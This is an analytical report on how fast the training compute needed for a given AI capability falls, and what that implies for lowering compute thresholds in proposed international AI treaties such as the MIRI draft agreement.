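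He checked this against nanochat, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that the roughly 600-fold saving might consist of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from optimisations and 8× from data, though he says he did not check the split carefully. If the split is right, only the algorithms and the data reduced the FLOP needed, by a combined factor of 40 in seven years. That is 1.7 a year, close to the experimental estimates.

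One commenter objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested six innovations when the field has produced more than 40, and listed over a dozen from recent Chinese models. A member of Gundlach's team replied that the paper covers only the period to mid-2023, the same period Ho and colleagues studied. The paper therefore does not show how much has changed since then, and a treaty violator would use the later methods. Byrnes raised his estimate for learning algorithms from 3–5× to 10× after the first round of comments.

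Another commenter argued that new kinds of training belong in the efficiency figure, because a small model that has learned to reason can match a larger one that has not. Byrnes agreed that such training was important but said he had left it out only because he was asking what explained the specific rates that others had quoted. The commenter's definition is better for a compute threshold, because a regulator cares only how much compute a dangerous model takes.

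In a third reply, a commenter defended trend fitting, arguing that Ho and colleagues had enough models from after 2018 to distinguish better algorithms from larger runs in principle. The commenter admitted that the results were very noisy.

### What this means for a falling threshold

If most past algorithmic gains appeared only as training runs grew, progress would be slower than the headline rate under a treaty that holds runs at a fixed size, and the treaty's threshold would not have to fall as fast. Forethought makes this argument about the MIRI draft, which assumes a threefold fall each year. Over five years, a threshold of 10^24 FLOP would need to drop to about 4 × 10^21 at that rate, but only to about 10^23 at 1.6-fold a year.

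Forethought uses a somewhat faster rate for small runs, with efficiency at 10^18 FLOP doubling every 13 months. It derives this from a 155-fold gain spread over 2017 to 2025. Gundlach spreads the same gain over 2012 to 2023, which gives a doubling every 18 months. Here too, the estimated doubling time depends about as much on the choice of dates as on the experiment.

It is also unclear whether these rates apply at the sizes that treaties would regulate, because the experiments used between about 10^16 and 10^19 FLOP and the MIRI thresholds are at 10^22 and 10^24. Extrapolating the fitted curves gives very large scale-dependent gains at those sizes. Most of those gains have already been made, since a treaty signed now would start from models that already use transformers and the Chinchilla balance. If researchers find another improvement of this type, the threshold would have to drop suddenly,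 perhaps by a factor of 10 or more, and a schedule with the same reduction every year would not handle that well.

Several findings would defeat the case for a slower schedule. One would be that the extrapolation from tiny models is wrong. Something else would then have to explain most of the 22,000-fold gain, and if that was better data or many untested methods, small runs may have benefited as much as large ones. Patel and Han suspect that better data even favours small runs, and distillation is the most obvious example.

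Like the trend fitted by Ho and colleagues, the experiments provide little evidence about the specific abilities a violator would want, since they measured text prediction and easy quizzes. Data and training aimed at one such ability could reduce the compute needed much faster than general progress does. Gundlach finds it more plausible that data drive most of the gains on specialised tests, such as advanced mathematics. None of the experiments covers reasoning training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an outside estimate that its gains are equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. Forethought expects those gains to depend on scale too, but says there is no conclusive evidence.

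All these rates describe research done mostly by people. Patel and Han report a suggestion by AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that AI systems could improve training data by trial and error, testing one selection of text after another. Each trial can be a small training run, so this kind of progress could speed up even under a treaty that kept every run small.

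## Estimates from released models and their prices

The controlled experiments stopped at about 10^19 FLOP, far below the sizes that treaties would regulate. Released models are closer to those sizes, and most of those in the studies below took between 10^23 and 10^26 FLOP to train. Their scores reflect everything their developers did to them, including reasoning training and training on other models' outputs. Researchers estimate each model's training compute and measure how quickly later models match a given score with less. Most of the resulting rates are well above threefold a year, but they are very uncertain because companies seldom publish the training compute of their best models and the tests used to compare models soon become too easy.

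### Putting models from different years on one scale

GPT-2 would score zero on a hard mathematics test from 2025, and a 2025 model would get nearly full marks on an easy test from 2019, so no single test can compare them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 tests into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They gave each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D, and assumed that:

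score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, and α measures how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. The scale's zero point is the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense. The first GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65. A single number misses some differences, since Claude models do better than the fit predicts on a coding test and worse on one that uses images. But the fit does not use dates or compute, so it assumes no trend in either.

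The next step relates capability to training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

The slope k is how much capability C increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer needs e^(Δb/k) times less compute to reach the same C.

To estimate k, Ho and colleagues needed models trained in the same way at different sizes. Only three families had enough data: Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average slope was 0.168. Among the most capable models, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year:

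e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 5.9

So the headline rate is about sixfold a year, but its slope rests on 12 models, and the three families disagree.

| Family used for the slope | k | Yearly fall in compute (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× (2–10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× (1–10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× (7–50) |

A low k means more compute improves performance only a little, so the equation assigns more of the improvement to better methods. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 gave such a low k. They trust its result less but had no strong reason to drop it, so they give an overall range of 1 to 50.

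Other reasonable choices also change the estimate. When Ho and colleagues took the slope from all models with known compute, the rate fell to 2.7-fold. That is probably too low because, as with the earlier fitted trends, newer models are both larger and better designed, so the slope includes some of the gain from better methods. A single regression on compute and date gave 20-fold. Tracking the models with the best methods for their size, rather than the most capable models, gave ninefold. All of these estimates assume k stays the same over time. If new methods help large runs more than small ones, k rises, and the rate at 10^25 FLOP would differ from the rate at 10^21. Ho and colleagues did not have enough models to test this.

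If a threshold is never lowered, the capability developers can reach under it keeps rising. By the same equation, better methods add about 0.3 units a year at fixed compute. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart, so developers would cover that distance in about three and a half years without using more compute. The range for the yearly gain is 0.1 to 0.5 units, so this could take about two to ten years.

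Ho and colleagues also found that growth at the frontier nearly doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Epoch AI, which maintains the index, dates the acceleration to the same month and notes that it roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If one new kind of training caused much of the gain, a rate measured over 2023 to 2025 combines a sudden jump with steadier progress. A schedule based on that rate would lower thresholds too slowly during the next such jump and too quickly in the slower years after it.

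### The cheapest model at each score

In an appendix, Ho and colleagues also estimated the gains without using the slope. They sorted models into overlapping capability bands 0.3 units wide, started with the first model in each band, and tracked later ones that reached the band with less compute than any before. Ten bands had enough models for an estimate. The compute needed fell twofold a year in the slowest band and 400-fold a year in the fastest, with a median of about tenfold.

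They consider this method unreliable and give an example. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after the AI company xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. If that trend continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million. It is much more likely that xAI used more compute than it needed.

Aaron Scher, the lead author of the MIRI draft agreement, made this his main method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published in December 2025. He combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten widely used tests. For scores at five-point intervals on the index, he found the models that reached each score with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them.

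| Score of at least | Yearly fall in compute | Models on the line | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16× | 7 | March 2023 – August 2025 |
| 10 | 70× | 3 | March 2023 – April 2024 |
| 15 | 11× | 6 | March 2023 – July 2025 |
| 20 | 8.6× | 8 | March 2023 – July 2025 |
| 25 | 210× | 7 | July 2024 – July 2025 |
| 30 | 17× | 5 | December 2024 – September 2025 |
| 35 | 26× | 5 | January – September 2025 |
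| 40 | 16× | 6 | January – September 2025 |
| 45 | 30,000× | 6 | February – September 2025 |
| 50 | 2.1× | 2 | August – September 2025 |
| 55 | 11× | 2 | August – September 2025 |
| 60 | 5.7× | 2 | August – September 2025 |

The median is 16-fold a year, so the compute needed halves every 2.9 months. Scher also took a weighted mean on a logarithmic scale, giving no weight to scores of 50 and above because they had so little data. The result was 57-fold, which he rounds to 60. It depends heavily on the score of 45, where he converted a steep fall over less than seven months into a yearly rate. Without that score, the weighted mean is about 25-fold.

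GPT-4, which scored 21.5 on the index, is the first model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20, because weaker earlier models lack either a score or a compute estimate. A model trained with less compute probably reached 5, and perhaps 10 or 15, before GPT-4 did, so the rows for those scores probably overstate how fast the required compute fell.

As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba whose training compute he could work out himself. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The usual formula of 6 × parameters × tokens, plus 10% for post-training, gives 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about 7.5 months later, took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP and did better on the tests. An 11-fold reduction in 7.5 months is about 46-fold a year. This comparison is more reliable than most because one developer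 made both models and published their main details, but Scher chose the pair partly because both models were near the frontier of efficiency when they came out.

### Outliers, leaked tests and noisy estimates

In the comments, one critic argued that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 had driven the results. Many people think their developers used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so any later model would look like a huge improvement. The critic wanted separate estimates for catching up with these two models and for catching up with more efficient ones such as GPT, Claude or Gemini.

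When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted mean fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16. He had already tried dropping the models on each line one at a time, and the slopes mostly remained steep. The critic conceded the point but noted that the drop in the mean was large for removing two models. Using only the compute estimates that Epoch AI rates as confident gave a weighted mean of 47 and a median of 13.

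The critic also complained that the method's results vary widely with choices that should hardly matter. Some lines show almost no progress, while one that includes Grok 4 shows a fall of more than 10^16-fold a year. Scher replied that this makes the exact number doubtful, but that even the low end of his results is mostly above threefold. That defence holds up fairly well, because ten of the twelve rows above show at least an eightfold fall.

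Errors in the compute estimates are a more serious worry. The method always picks the models that appear to have used the least compute, so a model whose compute outsiders underestimate is more likely to end up on the line. An early version of the analysis gave a rate of about 200-fold a year because of mistaken figures for two small models, which Scher found and corrected. Smaller errors of the same kind probably remain. The data also leave out many closed models whose compute outsiders cannot estimate. For instance, OpenAI's o1 would have been the first model at Grok 3's level and may have used less compute, which would have made that line less steep.

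Later models may also have an unfair advantage on the tests, because developers tune models to well-known tests and test questions leak into training data over time. Scher acknowledges both limitations. Ho and colleagues checked for tuning by comparing models' capability on tests that AI companies report with their capability on tests the companies do not report. Capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported tests, but the difference was not statistically significant. By their average slope, 0.12 units corresponds to about a factor of two in compute, so this kind of tuning could account for part of a sixfold or tenfold gain, but probably not most of it.

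After weighing his results against other work, Scher estimates a 20-fold gain a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. The critic agreed that threefold is too low for catch-up progress.

### Two forecasts for September 2026

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index and took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher forecast that a year later the least compute used to train a model scoring 65 would be about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold fall. The critic forecast 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about a 13-fold fall.

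| | Central forecast | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 |
| Critic | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 6 × 10^22 to 1 × 10^24 |

The date has passed, but nobody seems to have scored the forecasts publicly. Scoring them fairly would be hard because Artificial Analysis has since replaced some of the ten tests and changed the scale, so a 65 on the current index is not equivalent to a 65 in 2025. Somebody would have to run the small models of 2026 on the old tests and estimate their training compute. Even then, the result might not show who was right, since the critic's whole interval lies inside Scher's. A threefold fall, to about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, would have been just outside the critic's interval but still inside Scher's. The forecasts are more useful for showing how far the two agreed, since both expected the compute needed to fall by more than a factor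 of ten in a year, although the critic thought that the test scores would make progress look faster than it was.

### Distillation

When a model is distilled from a stronger one, its training compute figure leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model. A trend line through the models trained with the least compute therefore partly measures the compute needed to copy existing models. One commenter on Scher's post predicted, as an example, that OpenAI could not have made GPT-5 without first using about 2 × 10^26 FLOP on GPT-4.5.

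Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate. Scher included them, arguing that developers will use existing models to train new ones by default, so there is no principled reason to exclude them. When Ho and colleagues added the distilled models back, their estimate was about fivefold a year, slightly lower than before. This comparison is limited evidence of how much distillation matters, because companies often do not disclose whether they distilled a model, and some of the models classed as original were probably partly distilled. Ho and colleagues think that even o3, one of OpenAI's leading models in 2025, may have learned partly from GPT-4.5.

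For a treaty, Scher's choice is right wherever a violator can get access to a stronger model, especially one with publicly available weights. Governments have some control over the size of the effect, because a developer who cannot query a strong model cannot distil it. Scher mentions reports that Anthropic cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude. Restricting access this way might slow catch-up without restricting research, but it does nothing about models that are already public.

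Distillation also complicates the counting of FLOP. A developer can use a strong model to write training text and then train a small model on it. If a treaty counts only the final training run, the developer can stay below the threshold by shifting compute from that run to writing the text.

### Computation spent on answers

Reasoning models do better partly because they use more compute each time they answer. Scher scored them at their highest effort, which makes them look efficient to train because some of the compute has moved from training to use. Of his two Qwen models, the newer one took 11 times less compute to train but wrote about 60 million tokens to complete the index, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. He estimates that running the tests cost $38 with the newer model and $3.40 with the older one.

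Much of the saving came from better pre-training, not just from longer answers. Scher also compared the two models after pre-training, before either had learned to reason at length, and found them very close in ability on a different set of tests, although the newer one had used far less training compute.

Scher argued that the cost of answers hardly matters for catastrophic risk, because a task usually costs little in absolute terms. He cited a paper in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. In his view, if a group can afford to run a model at all, what matters is whether the model can do the task. His critic agreed that cost would be irrelevant for a model that could already cause a catastrophe cheaply, but thought models were still far from that point. The critic also thought that the most difficult tasks models can do cost enough for the expense to matter.

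This affects which rule a treaty relies on. A threshold on training compute does not count the compute a model uses to answer questions, so developers can raise a model's ability without getting closer to the threshold. If dangerous tasks turn out to need long reasoning by many copies of a model, a violator would also need many chips after training, and a cap on unmonitored clusters would still constrain it. If those tasks take little compute, the violator could be stopped only at the training stage. Some evidence suggests that running a strong model will not be much of an obstacle. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less on several measures.

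### What prices add

Prices are public, so they are easier to study than training compute. They also reflect the computation used to produce answers, as long as researchers measure the cost of completing a test instead of the price per token. The two measures differ because newer models use more tokens. By Scher's weights, the price per million tokens for a given score fell about 82-fold a year, much faster than the cost of achieving that score.

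*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) made this adjustment and found that the price of a given level of performance fell about five- to tenfold a year for leading models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Earlier estimates varied much more. One found a fall of 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another, and a study of token prices found falls ranging from 10-fold to 1,000-fold.

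More recently, Roodman and Bye of Epoch AI found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the lowest price of achieving a given test score fell 47% each quarter, or 13-fold a year. The full report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), covers prices since 2023 on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Prices fell faster on mathematics, at 16- to 19-fold a year, than on games, at 7- to 10-fold. In January 2025, one of OpenAI's o3 models could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

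Prices fell at a rate of 75-fold a year just after a model first reached a score, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the compute needed for training falls in the same way, a treaty threshold would have to come down fastest soon after a dangerous capability appears, and a schedule with equal yearly cuts would be too slow at the start. But Roodman and Bye suggest that part of the early drop may come from companies charging a premium until competitors catch up, which has no counterpart in training compute.

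Price is only an indirect measure of training compute for several other reasons. Chips get cheaper, which lowers prices without reducing the number of operations. Companies can sell below cost, and one reader of Roodman and Bye's article expected the curve to be much flatter once investors' losses were added back. More fundamentally, the price of an answer depends mainly on the size of the model, while training compute depends on both its size and the amount of text it learned from. A small model trained on far more text than usual can be cheap to run without using especially little training compute.

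Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove two of these influences. They controlled for competition by looking only at open models, which any company can host, and then divided out the fall in hardware prices. This left a decline of about threefold a year, which is close to the fitted trend for pre-training and well below Scher's estimate. However, the figure reflects the computation needed to run a model, so it would miss any saving that affects only training. Scher took the price evidence as a small reason to prefer lower rates than the 20 to 60 he had found.

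### What Anthropic has disclosed

Almost every rate based on training compute depends on estimates by outsiders, so a developer's own figures matter a lot. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, records how the company's models have improved at predicting text. Kaplan gave the same compute figure as his colleague Sam McCandlish, under 10^26 FLOP for most of that year's Claude models. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Kaplan as adding that many had used "considerably less" and notes McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes post-training.

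Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of these models' training compute have typically been too high. For example, Vladimir Nesov, who publishes such estimates, had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models took as much compute as 50,000 H100s would supply, but he halved that to 25,000 in a reply to backslashN. If outsiders made similar mistakes about earlier models, the catch-up rates in this section are too high as well. If they overestimated a leading model's compute by a factor of three, and a model with published compute matched it a year later, the measured fall in compute over that year would be three times too large. Kaplan's remark concerns models from 2026 and Scher's data end in 2025, so this is a reason for caution but does not by itself justify a correction.

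Kaplan's data also show how much capability can grow without any improvement in pre-training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The gain from 3.5 to 3.7 is 0.41 units on the scale of Ho and colleagues, and by their average slope a developer would have needed about 11 times more training compute to get it through scale alone. Part of the gain came from letting 3.7 Sonnet reason at length before it answered. The fitted trends and the ablations leave out this kind of progress, which is probably a large part of why released models give faster rates.

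OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set shared limits on development based partly on pre-training loss. Kaplan warned in response that limiting pre-training alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for good results. A treaty threshold that counted only pre-training FLOP would create the same incentive.

backslashN thought the disclosure was very bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. One proposal, Plan A, would let developers publish better algorithms on the assumption that governments monitor every cluster big enough to use them. If leading models need less compute than its drafters assumed, that assumption fails sooner. Nesov was less alarmed. He guessed that the new pre-training methods of 2026 were worth a factor of about three. On his figures, a model that took 3 × 10^26 FLOP before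 would still need 10^26 now, which would keep 1,000 H100s busy for more than three years.

### Comparing the rates

The studies disagree largely because they counted different things. Those that cover only pre-training estimate efficiency gains of roughly 1.6- to 3-fold a year. Those that also include post-training and distillation, or start from an unusually wasteful model, estimate about 6- to 60-fold. Released models are the most relevant evidence for a violator copying an existing capability, and most of that evidence fits a rate of about 5- to 20-fold a year. For a capability beyond any existing model, the lower half of that range seems more plausible, because the violator would have no model with that capability to distil.

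| Study | Period | Held fixed | Counted | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 trend | 2012–2023 | Error in predicting text | Pre-training FLOP | about 2.8× (1.8–5.3) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, ablations at 10^18 FLOP | 2012–2023 | Error in predicting text | Pre-training FLOP | 1.6× |
| Patel and Han, at 10^19 FLOP | 2019–2025 | Scores on ten easy tests | Pre-training FLOP | 1.6× |
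| Ho and colleagues, 2025 main estimate | 2023–2025 | Capability index | Training FLOP, without distilled models | 6× (1–50) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 direct check | 2023–2025 | Band on the capability index | Training FLOP | 10× (2–400) |
| Scher, median | 2023–2025 | Artificial Analysis score | Mostly pre-training FLOP, with distilled models | 16× |
| Scher, weighted mean | 2023–2025 | Artificial Analysis score | Mostly pre-training FLOP, with distilled models | 57× |
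| Scher, overall judgement | 2023–2026 | Capability in general | Training FLOP | 20× (2–200) |
| *The Price of Progress* | to 2025 | Test scores | Price of running the model | 5–10× |
| *The Price of Progress*, adjusted | to 2025 | Test scores, open models only | Price, after removing cheaper hardware | 3× |
| Roodman and Bye | 2023–2026 | Scores on five tests | Price of running the model | 13× |

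## What treaty drafts and laws say about changing a threshold

If the compute needed to copy an existing capability falls 5- to 20-fold a year, as most of the evidence from released models suggests, an agreement built on a compute threshold needs a procedure for lowering that threshold. Several published proposals include one, but they differ on who decides and what prompts a change. No proposal appears to set a numerical timetable.

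### Proposals from 2023 to 2025

In a March 2023 essay for TIME, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt to large training runs. He wanted governments to cap the compute anyone may use to train an AI system and to "move it downward over the coming years" as algorithms improve, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He gave no starting figure or rate of reduction and did not name a body to set them.

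Later that year, Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a treaty that would ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP (the Moratorium Threshold) and require states to regulate those above 10^21 FLOP (the Danger Threshold). Member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ban. Their policy plan, *Taking control* (2023), includes the same yearly meeting.

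In their summary of the treaty, Miotti and Wasil write that the thresholds "will need to be lowered over time". The article itself commits states only to a yearly review and to the view that dangerous systems will need less compute as algorithms improve. It does not specify what majority could change a figure or what evidence should prompt a change. Another article gives an international agency the power to adjust both thresholds, but states promise only to negotiate in good faith about creating that agency. Until the agency exists, lowering the threshold would take a diplomatic conference.

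Each cut to the Moratorium Threshold would also outlaw models that people already use, because the treaty bans possessing and using systems above the threshold as well as developing them, and it has no exemption for older models. The MIRI draft bans training runs but not existing models, so a cut would affect only later training.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals of this kind and found that most set lower thresholds than existing laws do. One, a draft treaty by Tolga Bilge, would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above 10^23 FLOP and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The campaign group PauseAI proposes regulating models above 10^25 FLOP, as well as models with very many parameters or expected abilities beyond those of GPT-4.

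Two later plans, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and three co-authors, 2024) and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2025), start with much higher thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists both as banning training above 10^27 FLOP and requiring a licence above 10^25. Both plans also limit processing speed.

| Proposal | Ban on training above (FLOP) | Other rules above (FLOP) | Limits on speed |
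|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^24 | 10^21 | None |
| Bilge | 10^23 outside a joint laboratory, 2.5 × 10^25 for everyone | None listed | None listed |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | Licence above 10^17 FLOP/s, ban above 10^19 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | Licence above 10^18 FLOP/s, ban above 10^20 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None | None fixed |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI draft) | 10^24, or 10^23 for further training of existing models | 10^22 | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents, about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s |

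The strictest of these proposals would limit an ordinary developer to 10^23 FLOP, and the loosest to 10^27. Even if algorithmic progress cut the compute needed for a given capability tenfold every year, it would take four years to cover that range. The starting threshold therefore matters about as much as the procedure for changing it.

Lowering the totals would require lowering the speed limits too, or developers could reach the new totals sooner. Under *A Narrow Path*, a developer running at the highest permitted speed would need 10^8 seconds, or about three years, to reach 10^27 FLOP. Under Aguirre's plan, it would need about four months. If governments cut the total tenfold and left the speed limits alone, those times would shrink to about four months under *A Narrow Path* and about 12 days under Aguirre's plan.

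Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, come closest to defining what would trigger a change. They give 10^25 FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling, and Koopmanschap and Barten later listed it as the plan's limit. An expert panel would meet regularly to revise the ceiling and could act quickly. It would set the new figure using a broad set of capability tests, and could adjust the ceiling when a model matches earlier performance with less compute than the previous best. Al Ramiah and colleagues consider such tests adequate for calibrating a compute figure if the panel leaves a substantial safety margin, but not for replacing the compute threshold, because nobody can test for unknown dangers. They don't specify which tests to use or how far the ceiling should move.

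### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues wrote the most detailed procedure. Besides the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP and the Monitored Threshold of 10^22, their draft bans post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP, a limit aimed at models that predate the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and the weights of many are public. Governments cannot stop people from running those models, but they might be able to stop large modifications. The largest cluster that needs no monitoring could reach 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days at full speed, so this ban is easier to break in secret than the ban on training a new model above 10^24.

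The cluster limit of 16 H100-equivalents covers memory as well as speed, to make it harder to spread one run over many small sites. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their host machines exceed 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together on a job. Scher and colleagues expect the limit might have to fall, for example to 8.

Two bodies control all these figures. The Coalition Technical Body, run by a Director-General, does the technical work, and the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, oversees it. The Council appoints the Director-General for four years and can recall the Director-General early, but it acts only by consensus, so neither country could do so alone.

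The Director-General may change the compute thresholds or the cluster limit immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it, and either member can veto it. The draft does not specify whether the Director-General may reimpose a lapsed change. The technical body proposes less urgent changes, which the Council can also veto. Another article allows the technical body to make these changes "subject to" a veto, which suggests that, unlike emergency changes, they stand if the Council does nothing. Negotiators would probably want to settle the question, since a government that dislikes a cut may find it easier to delay than to object openly.

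Changes to the agreement's main text need the Council's consensus. All the parties meet every three years to review the agreement, and Scher and colleagues concede that this interval may be too long for AI.

The consensus rule is presented as a protection against pressure to relax the thresholds. It does protect against that, but it also lets one country block a cut to a threshold, for instance because its companies would lose business or because it is secretly breaking the rules. Even if nobody can raise a threshold, it becomes less strict as algorithms improve, so deadlock favours weaker limits.

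The veto is less damaging for declared runs, because every run above the Monitored Threshold needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. If one country decided that 10^23 FLOP had become dangerous, its inspectors could reject every declared run above that level, whatever the official threshold. The technical body can also pause a run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring reveals worrying abilities. Neither option exists for runs below 10^22 FLOP, which need no approval, or for clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents. Lowering these two figures requires the agreement of both countries, and they matter most for finding secret work.

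A 30-day emergency power also suits halting new runs better than lowering the cluster limit. The Director-General could halt new declared runs the same day, but finding the owners of small clusters takes longer. The draft gives states 120 days to locate and register all clusters when the agreement begins, so an emergency order cutting the cluster limit to 8 would probably lapse before most of the newly covered owners had registered.

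The technical body would learn whether a cut is needed partly by testing models from declared runs. Scher and colleagues hope these tests will reveal progress that happens despite the ban on research. However, declared runs above the Monitored Threshold may use only methods on an approved list, which is meant to exclude new algorithms. The tests could therefore reveal gains from better data or prompting, but they would miss a new algorithm developed in secret. To detect such an algorithm, the technical body would have to rely on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

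The draft also lets the technical body permit runs above the Strict Threshold for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles or safety testing, unless the Council objects.

### Why the MIRI thresholds start low

Several models that were near the frontier in 2025 used more training compute than the Strict Threshold, including DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars.

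Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need. Companies forecast a large model's performance by fitting scaling laws to small runs, but those laws predict loss, and a forecaster still has to work out what a model with that loss could do. The laws also hold only if algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible response is to brake hard.

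Existing models may also be close to some of the dangerous abilities. AI companies had begun to report that they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI had said it planned to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. MIRI worries especially about AI systems that can do AI research, because the spread of such systems would make limits on that research harder to enforce.

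A third reason is that an agreement takes time to negotiate. MIRI imagines one taking effect one to two years after it published the draft. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP two years after drafting would match a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the time of drafting. If it falls tenfold each year, the later run would match one of 10^26 FLOP, which is more than the published compute of nearly any 2025 model. The low starting threshold might therefore leave no margin by the time the agreement takes effect.

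MIRI acknowledges that the draft is a gamble. MIRI assumes that 10^24 FLOP will not produce superintelligence with the methods that exist when the agreement begins, and that 10^22 FLOP will not do so even with methods developed illegally afterwards. It gave little weight to how easily inspectors could monitor the thresholds, which would have favoured higher ones, but it avoided setting them so low that hobbyists would break the rules by accident.

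Another possible goal is to prevent any model from being better than those already in use. People worried about unemployment might prefer this, since even modest gains could eliminate jobs. MIRI aims only to prevent superintelligence and other unacceptably dangerous systems, but it recommends nearly the same limits because it does not know how much more capable than current models a system would have to be to become that dangerous.

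Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting a limit below current practice. But arms treaties of that kind did not need yearly revision to keep their meaning, because a ton of warship was the same measure in 1930 as in 1922. Limits on nuclear tests may be a better comparison for a falling compute threshold.

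### Four ways to lower a threshold

The drafts mostly leave the decision to a panel or a conference. Negotiators could also choose a fixed yearly factor, a formula tied to measured efficiency, or a benchmark trigger like the one Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest. The methods differ in how quickly they respond, how easily someone could manipulate them, and how vulnerable they are to vetoes.

**A fixed factor.** The threshold after t years is T = T₀ ÷ f^t, where T₀ is the starting level and f is a factor the parties agree in advance. Nobody has to measure anything after signing, so there is no delay and little to manipulate. The threshold keeps falling unless the parties agree to stop it, so a deadlock doesn't leave it where it is. A country that strongly objected could still withdraw, but under the MIRI draft it would have to give 12 months' notice and give up its large clusters.

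Choosing f is difficult because estimates of the fall in required compute range from less than twofold to 60-fold a year, and a ban on research might slow it further. If f is too low, the threshold still loses force, though more slowly than a fixed one would, and if f is too high, the threshold forbids harmless work. At threefold a year, the Strict Threshold would fall to the present Monitored Threshold in a little over four years, and at tenfold a year it would do so in two. The Monitored Threshold would then have to fall as well. After four years at threefold, it would be about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in a day and a half at full speed, so ordinary university projects would need approval.

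A formula can tie the threshold to measured efficiency: T = T₀ ÷ E, where T₀ is the original threshold and E is the gain in efficiency since the agreement began. The threshold would adjust if progress turned out faster or slower than expected, but the parties would have to agree on a value for E every year. Ho and colleagues' 2025 study of released models gave a central estimate of sixfold a year, with a range of 1 to 50 times. Across that range, a threshold of 10^24 FLOP could stay the same after a year or fall to 2 × 10^22. The measurements also arrive late. The study behind the standard threefold figure appeared in 2024 and used models released up to 2023.

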